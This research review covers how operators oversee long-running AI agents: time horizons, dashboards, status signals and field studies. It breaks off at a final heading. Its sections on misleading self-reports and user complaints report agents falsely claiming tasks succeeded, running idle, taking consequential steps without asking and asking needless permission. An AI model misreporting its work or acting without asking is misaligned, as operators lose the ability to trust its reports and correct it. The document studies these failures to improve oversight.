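# Monitoring load and status visibility for people overseeing long-running AI agents

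## Long-running agents and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. The operator is the person responsible for one or more running agents, whether or not that person is watching them. When a task takes an agent two minutes, the operator can sit and watch. But agents now work for hours, and one operator often runs several at once, so the operator needs another way to find out which are making progress.

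Status visibility is how easily an operator can tell what each agent is doing and whether it is working, waiting, stuck or finished. Monitoring load is the time and mental effort operators spend following agents, answering them and regaining the context of work that has progressed since they last checked. Most research on these topics that involves AI agents looks at software developers, who were early and heavy users.

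### What happens in a run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. They counted a program as an agent only if it uses tools to plan and act on its own towards a user's goal, which excluded programs that only complete lines of code. Such an agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text, and a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, that carries out the model's requests. In each tool call, the model writes a request, such as a shell command, and the scaffold executes it. The scaffold then adds the output to the text the model reads before writing its next request.

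A run is everything an agent does on one assigned task, including work it starts in other tools. It ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another request, when the run reaches a time or token limit (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), or when something breaks.

A single agent run can spread across several programs and machines. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an operator asks an agent to find out why a shop's recommendation model got worse last month, and to retrain it. The agent starts in a terminal, reading code and old training logs. It finds that a data supplier has changed its file format, so it opens the supplier's documentation in a browser. It then starts two subagents (agents started by another agent), one to rewrite the code that reads the files and one to look for damage in older records. Each subagent has its own loop and transcript,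 and returns only a short summary to the first agent. The first agent then submits a training job to a rented cloud machine. The submit command returns a job number within a second or two, but the training runs for five hours on a machine whose activity does not appear in the terminal.

By mid-afternoon, information about this single run is spread across a terminal, a browser, two subagent transcripts and the cloud provider's job page, and none of them shows its full status. The terminal will show nothing new for hours if the training is going well, or if the job crashed in its first minute and the agent has not checked. In the second case the run has stalled, meaning that it has stopped making progress without ending or reporting a problem.

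Operators commonly have more than one such run to follow. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers in their own organisation at Microsoft who already worked with parallel coding agents. Eight usually had three sessions open at once, and on average the group estimated that they did 45% of their coding in parallel sessions. They also described losing track of which session was doing what. The participants were enthusiasts picked for their experience, so the figures are weak evidence about the average developer.

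### How long agents can work

The usual measure of how long a task an AI model can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that estimates the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

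METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of 60 minutes (confidence interval 32 to 106) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, and 320 minutes, or more than five hours (170 to 729), for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that would take people far longer and found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

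The hours in an agent's time horizon measure how hard a task is, based on how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR points out that a five-hour horizon does not mean the agent can run for five hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast as a person would take two hours to finish a task that takes the person eight. Waiting for a cloud machine or for someone to answer a question can add hours in which the agent does nothing. METR's own testing gives some idea of the gap between working time and calendar time. A full evaluation takes around 1,000 runs, which in theory need about a day, but broken infrastructure, task fixes, set-up and human review stretch the process to at least one to two weeks.

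An operator has to distinguish the time horizon, which indicates how large a task is worth handing over, from the elapsed time, which determines how long somebody has to monitor the work.

At the 50% time horizon, an agent fails half its attempts, but the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator therefore cannot tell from a task's length whether a rerun could succeed.

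The exact number of hours is less certain than the growth trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

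METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work because they come with clear instructions and, for the headline figure, answers that a program can check. Models do less well where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, though METR now rates the newest models as borderline on such tasks, up from clearly short a year ago. An operator can therefore hand over several hours' work at a time but must still judge whether it was the right work.

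### Supervisory control

People oversaw machines that work on their own long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the standard account from the 1960s onwards, while studying remote manipulators and undersea vehicles. He called the arrangement supervisory control. A person sets the goals and instructs a computer, which does the moment-to-moment work through its own sensors and motors. The person watches, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome how to instruct the computer better.

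The description fits coding agents well enough that Long and colleagues build on it, dividing the supervisor's work into coordination and monitoring. Coordination means splitting a project into tasks, working out how the tasks depend on each other, and assigning them to agents. Monitoring means tracking live activity, noticing when a session finishes, fails, stalls or needs input, and deciding which session to attend to.

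Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers and found that they oversee agents in four ways. Before the agent starts work, developers restrict what it may do and draw up a plan with it. They then watch some of the work as it happens and review the result afterwards. This is close to Sheridan's cycle. Monitoring is only one part of this oversight, and restrictions set in advance can reduce the need for it. For example, an operator who has barred an agent from touching the production database does not need to watch for that particular mistake.

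Researchers have studied supervisory control in power stations, cockpits and hospital wards for decades, and much of what they learned concerns human attention, which has not changed. But an agent creates new things to monitor as it works, as happened in the recommendation-model run. The designers of a control room can give each pump and valve its own gauge because they know beforehand which ones exist, whereas nobody can lay out an agent's full panel in advance.

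### Situation awareness

To step in sensibly, a supervisor needs what psychologists call situation awareness. In 1995, the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave the definition most researchers use. It has three levels, each depending on the one below.

- Perception is noticing the relevant facts. The operator of the recommendation-model run sees that the terminal last changed 40 minutes ago and that the cloud page lists the training job as "pending".
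- Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean together. The job is in a queue for a free machine, so the agent has not crashed, but the training has not begun either.
- Projection is anticipating what comes next. If the job starts at six in the evening and runs for five hours, the new model will be ready at eleven, and any error in it will sit there until morning unless somebody checks.

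An operator can have the lower levels of awareness without the higher ones. For example, someone who sees "pending" and takes it to mean "nearly done" has read the status correctly but misunderstood it, and will plan their evening around the wrong finish time.

Status visibility is a property of the tools and doesn't guarantee situation awareness, which is a state of the operator's mind. Even when a screen shows every fact the operator needs, the operator may remain unaware of the situation because absorbing those facts takes effort.

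### Why more visibility can mean more load

Reading agents' output takes a lot of time, because agents write far faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads ordinary English prose at about 5.3. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, and three agents together write about twenty times as fast or more. They also cite a figure from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that a single user task generates roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words, which would take more than thirteen minutes to read at average speed.

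Given these numbers, showing operators everything an agent does gives them too much to read. Developers skim long transcripts or ignore them, so they miss much of the added information. Showing only a single word, such as "running", beside each task reduces the monitoring load, but it hides the difference between a run that is working and one that stalled an hour ago. Dhanorkar and colleagues note the same tension in the wider literature on oversight, where aids that help people understand a system also add to their workload.

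Better design can ease the trade-off. Long and colleagues built a planning tool, an activity log and a dashboard that summarises what each agent is doing. They had 16 developers work on short coding tasks with and without these tools. With the tools, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported less effort in tracking the agents. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. People apparently need more information to judge the quality of an agent's work than to see that it is progressing.

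In the same experiment, however, developers supervised on average one more agent at the busiest moment with the tools than without them. If operators use the attention they save to start more runs, their total load may not fall even though each run demands less.

### Three views of the operator's part

People who design and study long-running agents disagree about where operators should direct their limited attention. One view is that the state of every run should stay on display, because operators cannot correct problems they cannot see, and that operators should decide when to step in.

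An agent can also ask permission before risky actions, such as deleting data or spending money. It makes an approval request and pauses until a person allows or refuses the action. Nobody has to watch the agent between these requests.

The remaining approach is exception-based supervision, in which a person is called only when needed. No one watches a run until it meets a stated condition, such as a breached spending limit or half an hour without progress. The agent or an automatic monitor then passes the problem to a person, which is called escalation.

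Each view rests on assumptions about people and machines that evidence can test, and the views part on three questions.

Keeping every run in view works only if the operator can follow them all and continue to notice problems. The relevant research covers fan-out, the number of agents or robots one operator can keep usefully busy at once, and the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch.

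In exception-based supervision, overseers take the absence of a message to mean that a run is going well. Silence can also mean that the run has stalled or that the monitor itself has failed. Some systems therefore send a heartbeat, a small signal at fixed intervals that shows a process is still running, though not whether it is making progress.

An alert is any signal meant to draw the operator's attention to a run, including approval requests. People who have seen many alerts that needed no action respond to later ones more slowly or less often, which is called alarm fatigue. Approval fatigue is a version of this problem specific to permission requests, in which an operator who has granted dozens of routine requests starts granting them without reading them.

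## How operators lose track of what is running

An operator can lose track of a run even when every tool works as intended. The following example is invented, but its displays behave like those of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and Amazon's AWS Batch, which runs jobs on rented cloud machines.

### An invented run, hour by hour

An operator asks an agent to retrain a shop's recommendation model on two years of sales data, then test it against a supplier's current product list. She turns to other work.

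At 14:06 the agent submits the training job, which joins a queue for a free cloud machine. At 14:10 it opens a browser session on the supplier's website and requests the product list, which takes the website an hour to prepare. At 14:15 it starts a subagent to write the test. The subagent finishes at 14:40 and returns a short summary. The agent has nothing more to do until the training ends, so it stops after writing that training is under way, but the job is still in the queue. The job starts at 16:15 and takes five hours.

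| Time | Terminal | Session list | Browser | Cloud job page | Actual state of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:15 | "Subagent started" | Working | Preparing file | Runnable | Job in queue, subagent writing the test |
| 14:45 | Empty prompt | Idle | Preparing file | Runnable | Job in queue |
| 15:30 | Empty prompt | Idle | File ready, link expires 17:10 | Runnable | Job in queue, nobody has fetched the product list |
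| 17:30 | Empty prompt | Idle | Link expired | Running | Model in training, product list missing |
| 21:15 | Empty prompt | Idle | Link expired | Succeeded | Model ready but untested |

The operator next looks at the terminal at 17:30 and finds an empty prompt below the message from 14:40. If she believes the message, she expects the model at about 19:40, more than an hour and a half before training ends. If she skips it, the empty prompt could mean the agent has finished or is waiting for her. Either way, she does not learn that the supplier's link has expired. After training ends at 21:15, the agent will not run the test until somebody types a new instruction.

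Each status in the table accurately describes its own part of the run. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* defines an "idle" session as one that has nothing to do and is ready for the next prompt, which is true of this session from 14:40 onwards. "Runnable" is also accurate for a job waiting for a machine. But the operator wants to know the state of the whole run, and none of her screens show the last column of the table.

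Operators lose track of what is running because of scattered state, forgotten context, too much output and misleading self-reports from agents. One problem tends to lead to the next. An operator who cannot see the whole run in one place has to remember it, and when her memory fails she can go back to the transcript. If the transcript is too long to read, she asks the agent, whose answer may be misleading.

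### Scattered state

Software makers have begun to show agent sessions together on one screen. Claude Code's agent view lists an operator's background sessions and puts those that need attention near the top. But subagents don't get their own rows, and a session open in another terminal doesn't appear until the operator moves it into the background.

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists separate places to check on other kinds of work. One command lists whatever is running in the background of the current session, and another lists scripted workflows that use many subagents. Named subagents show their status in a menu that opens when the operator types `@`. The `/agents` command sounds as if it opens agent view, but it only prints a notice about where subagent files are.

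A job on a cloud service has another page to check. According to AWS's *Job states* (2026), a job starts as "submitted" and passes through further states until it succeeds or fails. AWS warns on its Compute Blog that a job can stay in an early state without its owner realizing that it hasn't run yet. Even "succeeded" means only that the program exited with code zero, which usually indicates that it met no error. A training program can exit with code zero even if the model it produced is useless.

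Many developers who run several agents arrange their screens to monitor them all at once. Long and colleagues asked 14 interviewees, who typically had three sessions open, to share their screens and walk through a real project. Ten had arranged their windows so they could check every session at a glance. Five of them split the main screen between two to four sessions, which made the windows so small that fine detail was easy to miss. Two stacked their terminals and watched the small spinner in each tab, and three kept one main session large with the others in a side panel. The remaining four interviewees gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.

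None of these layouts solved the problem, because participants often missed updates when they turned away even briefly. One participant, who compared managing three sessions to being a quarterback, admitted to overlooking alerts when absorbed in one of them. The layouts also work for only a limited number of sessions. The most that each participant had run at once this way ranged from three to eight, although one had spread small, separate jobs across 20 sessions in the cloud.

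### Forgotten context

When no screen shows the whole run, the operator has to keep track of it from memory. The way people come to run agents in parallel makes this harder. Long and colleagues found that developers usually opened another session to fill time while waiting for the first. As a result, they were thinking about something else by the time the first session needed their input.

One participant described concentrating on the details of one window and then being unable to remember, or even find, the instructions given to Copilot in another. An operator who has forgotten her instructions can read every status correctly and still be unable to tell whether the agent is doing what she asked. In the invented run, she would recognize that the expired link is a problem only if she remembered that the test needs the product list.

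Seven of the 14 participants dealt with this by keeping log files. One kept a journal for each issue, and another had a file for each task with its plan, the attempts so far and the remaining work. Developers also fed these files into the next session to give the agent background. Some participants limited how much they had to track. One worked on a single screen, and another stuck to one branch (a separate line of changes to the code) at a time because several became confusing too quickly.

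A log restores context only if it is accurate. Developers often leave the agent to write the log, so a file that looks like an independent record may be the agent's own account of its work.

### Too much output

A session's transcript contains most of what an operator might have forgotten, but few people read it. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions between developers and an AI assistant in a code editor, describes how file reads, commands, edits and long replies pile up in a single stream. The developers asked the assistant whether the task was finished, or told it to write its changes into a progress file, instead of scrolling back to see what it had done.

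The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had made similar choices. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who looked at its logs skimmed them. One read the plan beforehand and the result afterwards and did not care what happened in between. Several treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done, which saved them a lot of reading but works only if the agent follows its plan.

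Automatic summaries give operators less to read, but operators still depend on what the agent reports. Agent view reduces each session to one line. While the session is working, that line changes at most every 15 seconds and draws on the session's recent output. A small language model rewrites it when the agent finishes its turn, and every few minutes during a long turn. According to Anthropic, the line for a working session shows the session's own description of what it is doing. In the invented run, a summary of the agent's last message would repeat that training was under way.

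### Misleading self-reports

The best evidence on how often such reports are wrong comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public, and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. After a second pass to remove unsupported cases, 16,118 episodes remained. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

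In 22.58% of these breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success for something incomplete or unchecked. For example, an agent would announce that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the next exchange would show that it had not. The figure counts only false reports that a developer noticed and disputed, so it leaves out any that nobody caught. It is also a share of breakdowns, not of all sessions, many of which may have had no breakdowns.

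False reports made up a larger share of breakdowns in command-line sessions, where people tend to hand over larger tasks, than in code editors (26.66% against 20.36%). But breakdowns of every kind were rarer per turn on the command line, so agents there may have made false reports less often.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of breakdowns fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and completed tasks more readily than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. The trend is less certain than the totals because it was not statistically significant within editor or command-line sessions taken separately, and the growing number of command-line sessions could account for some of it.

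An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. When the invented agent wrote that training was under way, its evidence was a job number, which showed only that the cloud service had accepted the job. One developer in the Dhanorkar interviews had the impression that an agent's explanations of its actions are wrong about a tenth of the time. The developer added that the agent sounds very confident in those cases too, so operators can't tell from its tone that an explanation is wrong.

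### Noticing trouble and stepping in

Since operators cannot read everything, they look for signs that a session needs them. Long and colleagues identified four signals that most often prompted their participants to step in:

- The agent finished, so the session was free for its next task.
- The agent asked for clarification.
- An error or bug appeared.
- Something took much longer than it should have, such as a deployment that normally needs two or three minutes and was still going after ten.

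Participants most consistently missed questions and errors, the two signals that called for an immediate response. This is probably because they watched for a spinner to halt or a dot to stop blinking, which can happen both when a task is finished and when a question is waiting for an answer. They would return to a session and find that it had been waiting for a reply, which one participant described as wasting the agent's time. Long and colleagues later built a dashboard that makes a session blink when it needs attention.

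The 17 developers in the Dhanorkar study relied on even rougher cues. They rarely monitored an agent in real time, and of their four forms of oversight (limits, planning, monitoring and review), they talked most about review. When they detected trouble during a run, it was often because the run or conversation had become abnormally long. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing random things nobody had requested.

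Operators notice such a cue only after the time has passed, and stepping in then may not save the run. One developer found that giving agents the right context did not get them back on track, and now stops the agent, rewrites the prompt and starts again. Another also found mid-run corrections unreliable. Restarting loses little time on a task of a few minutes, but on a five-hour run it can lose most of an afternoon.

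The interviews, held in July and August 2025, cannot show how people handle runs of that length, because the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why they monitored so little. The agents finished quickly, so developers could glance at the run or just review the output afterwards. People with hours-long runs might watch more closely because they have more to lose, or less closely because they can't watch a terminal all afternoon. Developers also kept tasks small partly to make each result easier to check, and operators who hand over a whole afternoon's work at once lose that safeguard.

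### What users report going wrong

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected many more complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected, excluding service outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The researchers had set the model to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

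Six of the categories concern status, silence or interruptions, and together they make up nearly two-fifths of the reported failures.

| Category | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running or using resources without making progress | 15.4% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Gives a false account of what it did | 10.3% |
| Premature termination | Stops before the task is complete | 4.5% |
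| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Environment misrepresentation | Misstates the condition of files, services or other things it works on | 3.2% |
| Over-escalation | Asks for permission or input that it does not need | 1.2% |

Unbounded or idle execution is the largest of all 23 categories. Mittal and colleagues wrote short scenarios based on the posts, and in one, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an app, sees a spinner and goes for coffee. Twenty minutes later the agent is still "thinking" and has not changed any files. After half an hour it has used up the user's daily allowance. The spinner hid the fact that nothing was getting done, the reverse of the invented run, where an idle prompt hid a job in progress.

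The percentages describe what people post about, which is a poor guide to what they experience. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five categories of problem and said whether they had experienced them. Of the 17 people who considered idle execution, 11 had experienced it. Across the 23 categories, the ranking on Reddit bore no relation to the ranking in the survey (correlation 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The low figure for over-escalation therefore does not show that needless questions are rare. Survey participants rated their seriousness at an average of 1.93 on a five-point scale, among the lowest scores, and people may not bother to post about minor irritations.

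The survey also suggests that operators who say they seldom lose track of their agents may have forgotten the times when they did. Before seeing any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific failure of the relevant kind, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. After they had read the scenarios, each category was recognised from experience by at least one participant.

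Participants also expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated false accounts of completed work and consequential steps taken without asking as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are the opinions of 14 to 17 people per category, so they cannot show how often users actually miss such failures. They do suggest that users recognize the danger of an agent that appears to be working normally.

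The share of reports involving failures in stopping and resource use grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest this may be because people now hand over larger tasks, which gives agents more room to waste time. They found only three papers proposing ways to reduce idle execution, none of them tested on agents working on a user's behalf, and no agreed name for the problem.

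### How far the samples generalise

Microsoft researchers led or took part in all three studies that questioned operators directly, and most participants had similar backgrounds. The 14 people interviewed for ParallelPilot came from one research organisation, and half were doctoral students on internships. In the Dhanorkar study, 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The 73 survey participants came from inside and outside Microsoft, but 45% were software engineers and another 32% worked in research.

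The causes of losing track do not seem limited to these workplaces. Tang and colleagues found false self-reports throughout a collection of public software projects, but that collection draws partly on the same archive of logs as *Programming by Chat*, so the two are not fully independent. On Reddit, complaints about stopping and resources, including idle execution, were most common in two communities for people who run models on their own computers, a very different setting from a large firm with a generous budget. Outside software, the research institute Data & Society (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory and examined three kinds of oversight similar to those the developers described: monitoring agents as they worked, steering them, and reconstructing afterwards what they had done.

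The frequencies are less certain, and may be too high or too low for other users. Someone with one agent and one window has less to lose track of than an enthusiast with five. But developers can compare versions of a file, run tests and write a script to watch a log, while a person whose agent books travel or answers customers has fewer ways to check what it reports. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble than their participants did. Those participants also had ample computing budgets and gave little thought to cost, whereas one stalled run can use up the whole allowance of a user with a daily limit.

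None of these studies followed operators through runs lasting several hours and recorded when they looked, what they believed and whether they were right. The interviews and the survey depend on memory, which the survey found to be poor. The session logs record messages and the agent's actions but not what the operator looked at or believed, so they would not show that an operator had misread an idle prompt and gone home.

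## The case for keeping every run in view

An operator can correct a run only if she learns that something is wrong while there is still time to act. In the invented run, the supplier's product list was ready at 15:10 and its link expired at 17:10. At any time between, one instruction to the agent would have saved the file, but her terminal showed only an empty prompt. Supporters of keeping every run in view argue that all other forms of control depend on noticing the problem, because nobody intervenes in a process they believe is fine.

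In 1994 the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen published ten rules of thumb for interface design. The first, visibility of system status, is that a system should give users prompt feedback about what is going on. An ordinary program might do this with a progress bar or a message confirming a save. An agent does far more between user actions, so its user has more to keep up with.

Visibility can also help with problems that nobody foresaw. Approval requests cover only actions that somebody has classed as risky, and exception rules cover only conditions that somebody thought to write down. Neither covers the expiring link, because downloading a product list is harmless and few people would write a rule about it. An operator who could see the link and its expiry time would probably have understood the problem at once.

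Operators also have preferences they never told the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works with web pages, files and code. Several participants changed their goals once they saw partial results, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. When the agent compared aquarium ticket prices, it assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

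### The monitoring duty in EU law

European law treats monitoring as a necessary part of oversight. The current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

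Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It does not require a dashboard or continuous watching. It does require that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That requirement implies that a person who can see a system may still misjudge it.

The duty covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* dates the start of the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. An agent that retrains a shop's recommendation model would normally fall outside both groups. Article 14 therefore shows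 what lawmakers think oversight requires, but it does not legally bind most of the agents that developers run today.

### Joining events from several tools

A dashboard that shows a whole run in one place must first capture events from each tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for recording what software does. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation with its start time, end time and any error. A set of linked spans is a trace. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, published by OpenTelemetry, defines standard names for what agents do. A program records `invoke_agent` when it calls an agent and `execute_tool` when the agent uses a tool, with details such as the agent's name and the tokens it used. Recording the instructions and messages is optional, so a trace may show that a command ran for four minutes but not why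 the agent ran it.

The dashboard then has to group related events. The conventions include a conversation identifier for this purpose, and Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, requires it on every span in an agent's conversation. For work that involves subagents, Honeycomb also requires each agent to have its own name and any agent that calls another to record the handoff. In the invented run, these records would connect the subagent that wrote the test to the retraining task.

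An operator may give an agent three unrelated tasks in one conversation, or restart a failed task in a new conversation, so a conversation doesn't always correspond to a single run. A dashboard that tracks runs therefore needs an identifier for each run, which every tool or connecting program attaches to its events.

Some of the most important events never reach the trace. In the invented run, the trace would include the command that submitted the training job but not the training itself, so the dashboard has to use the job number to get the job's status from the cloud service and record it under the same run. Tracing software also normally sends a span only when the operation ends, so a command that hangs for an hour is missing from the trace for that hour.

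The shared format is unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, were still labelled "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. Anyone who builds a dashboard now should expect to adjust it as the names change.

Once the events are in one place, the dashboard can combine facts to work out the run's state. The hypothetical agent's session is labeled "idle" from 14:40 onwards, but that label could mean at least four different states.

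| Agent session | Training job | Test result | State of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Runnable | None | Waiting for a machine |
| Idle | Running | None | Training |
| Idle | Succeeded | None | Waiting for an instruction to run the test |
| Idle | Succeeded | Recorded | Ready for review |

Somebody has to write such rules, or have a language model infer the state, and either method can leave something out. The rules in the table ignore the product list. At 17:30 they would give the state as "Training", which is true but omits the expired link. This weakens the argument about unforeseen problems, because a dashboard also reflects what its designers thought to include. The operator can catch what the rules miss only if she can get from the short status to the underlying events.

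### ParallelPilot's records and status cards

Long and colleagues built most of these steps into ParallelPilot, for sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. A background program checks Copilot's stored conversations every two seconds and maintains three layers of records:

- Raw records hold the full log of events, prompts and replies, with their times.
- Session memory is a document of medium length that covers the context, decisions, progress and main events.
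- Tracking summaries are one-line updates for the dashboard.

A small language model writes the two shorter layers whenever the conversation advances, so a developer doesn't have to interrupt the agent to ask for a recap. These layers, like the summaries in Claude Code's agent view, can repeat an agent's false claims.

The dashboard shows each task as a card in one of three columns, for finished, current or upcoming work. The card for a running task is blue and lists the files the agent has touched above a one-line summary. A second language model checks the logs for errors, questions and long inactivity. When it finds one, the card turns yellow, blinks and shows a short explanation. The developer can open the terminal with one click and answer the agent directly.

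When an agent reports that it has finished a task, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result. The task moves to the "done" column only when the developer confirms it. This is a sensible precaution because agents often claim success for unfinished work, although a developer in a hurry can confirm without checking.

### Tying progress to evidence

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating what an agent reports from what it can back up. The paper's desktop program shows about three dozen projects on a laptop screen, each with a percentage and a progress bar. It covers work by Claude Code and by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

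A coding agent first drafts the project's goal and a checklist with a weight for each item. Other agents do the work, so they report against a list they did not write. When one of them finishes a task, it writes a receipt listing the result, the supporting files, anything blocking further work and the next step. The Desk accepts the receipt only if its items are on the current checklist and its files are inside the project folder and match their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file is altered. If a file changes later, the Desk keeps the last valid figure and flags the project.

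In one demonstration project, a set of 30 baseline experiments makes up 30% of the total. A receipt records that the agent has completed 23 of them, up from 17. The six additional experiments are a fifth of the set, so they add six points and raise the project from 58.4% to 64.4%. Before the update, receipts supported 47 points. The other 11.4 came from an agent's earlier estimate, which the Desk draws in a lighter shade and labels with its date.

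The checks make some false claims harder to make. An agent cannot raise its progress bar by citing a file that does not exist or one that has changed since it wrote the receipt. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the agent cited. The file may still contain a useless model or a badly designed test, and a checklist that omits an important step will still produce a reassuring percentage. Users can inspect the file and the checklist themselves, but this takes time.

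A receipt also arrives only when an agent finishes something. An agent that stalls halfway through a task sends none, and its project looks the same as one where work is going well but slowly. The Desk does show the date of each project's latest evidence, so an attentive operator might guess that something is wrong.

Ye and colleagues have used the program since September 2026, and about 30 members of their laboratory now use it to review overnight work and to resume projects after time away. In one workspace in early November, ten of 36 projects were blocked or waiting for a decision. One hardware project was only 25% complete even though all 30 component checks had passed, because the agents had not finished integrating the components. A display that counted only passed checks would have made the project look finished. These are the developers' own impressions, and they have not yet run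 their planned comparison with an ordinary project table.

### The ParallelPilot trial

Long and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with 16 developers at one company. All had some experience with parallel agents, though 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Eleven said they often missed changes in an agent's status.

Each participant in the trial worked both with ParallelPilot and without it. They spent 20 minutes on each of two small applications, one for dating and one for shopping. The researchers varied which application and which set of tools came first. Each application had six tickets (small units of work), including two that required changes to the same file and two that depended on each other. Without ParallelPilot, participants could still open several Copilot sessions, plan with the assistant and keep notes.

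| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Noticing that an agent had finished, stalled or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
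| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Feeling of control over agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trust in the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

The number of participants who completed all six tickets rose from eight to 14, and 14 of the 16 preferred ParallelPilot. The gain in speed may be larger than measured, since people who finished early had no more tickets to do. Six of the eight who started with ParallelPilot also carried some of its planning habits into the second block.

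It is less clear that the dashboard caused the gain. ParallelPilot also includes a planning tool that identifies which tasks would interfere with each other and divides the tasks among agents. Participants whose ratings for planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute (a correlation of 0.62). Those whose ratings for monitoring improved most felt more efficient, but Long and colleagues found no significant link between that improvement and the amount they completed. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 16 people, but it gives some reason to think that developers got more done because their agents stopped interfering with each other, and that the dashboard mainly made the work less tiring.

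Participants rated their own awareness. Nobody stopped them partway through to ask what each agent was doing and check their answers against the logs. They also knew which of the two setups was the new tool. The rise in noticing is large enough that it is hard to attribute to politeness alone, but politeness may explain some of it.

Participants' awareness of the overall work improved more than their awareness of individual agents. Their rating for knowing what each agent was working on rose from 4.00 to 5.06, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. One participant said that with ParallelPilot they would focus less on each agent and more on overall progress.

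### Errors that people miss in a full record

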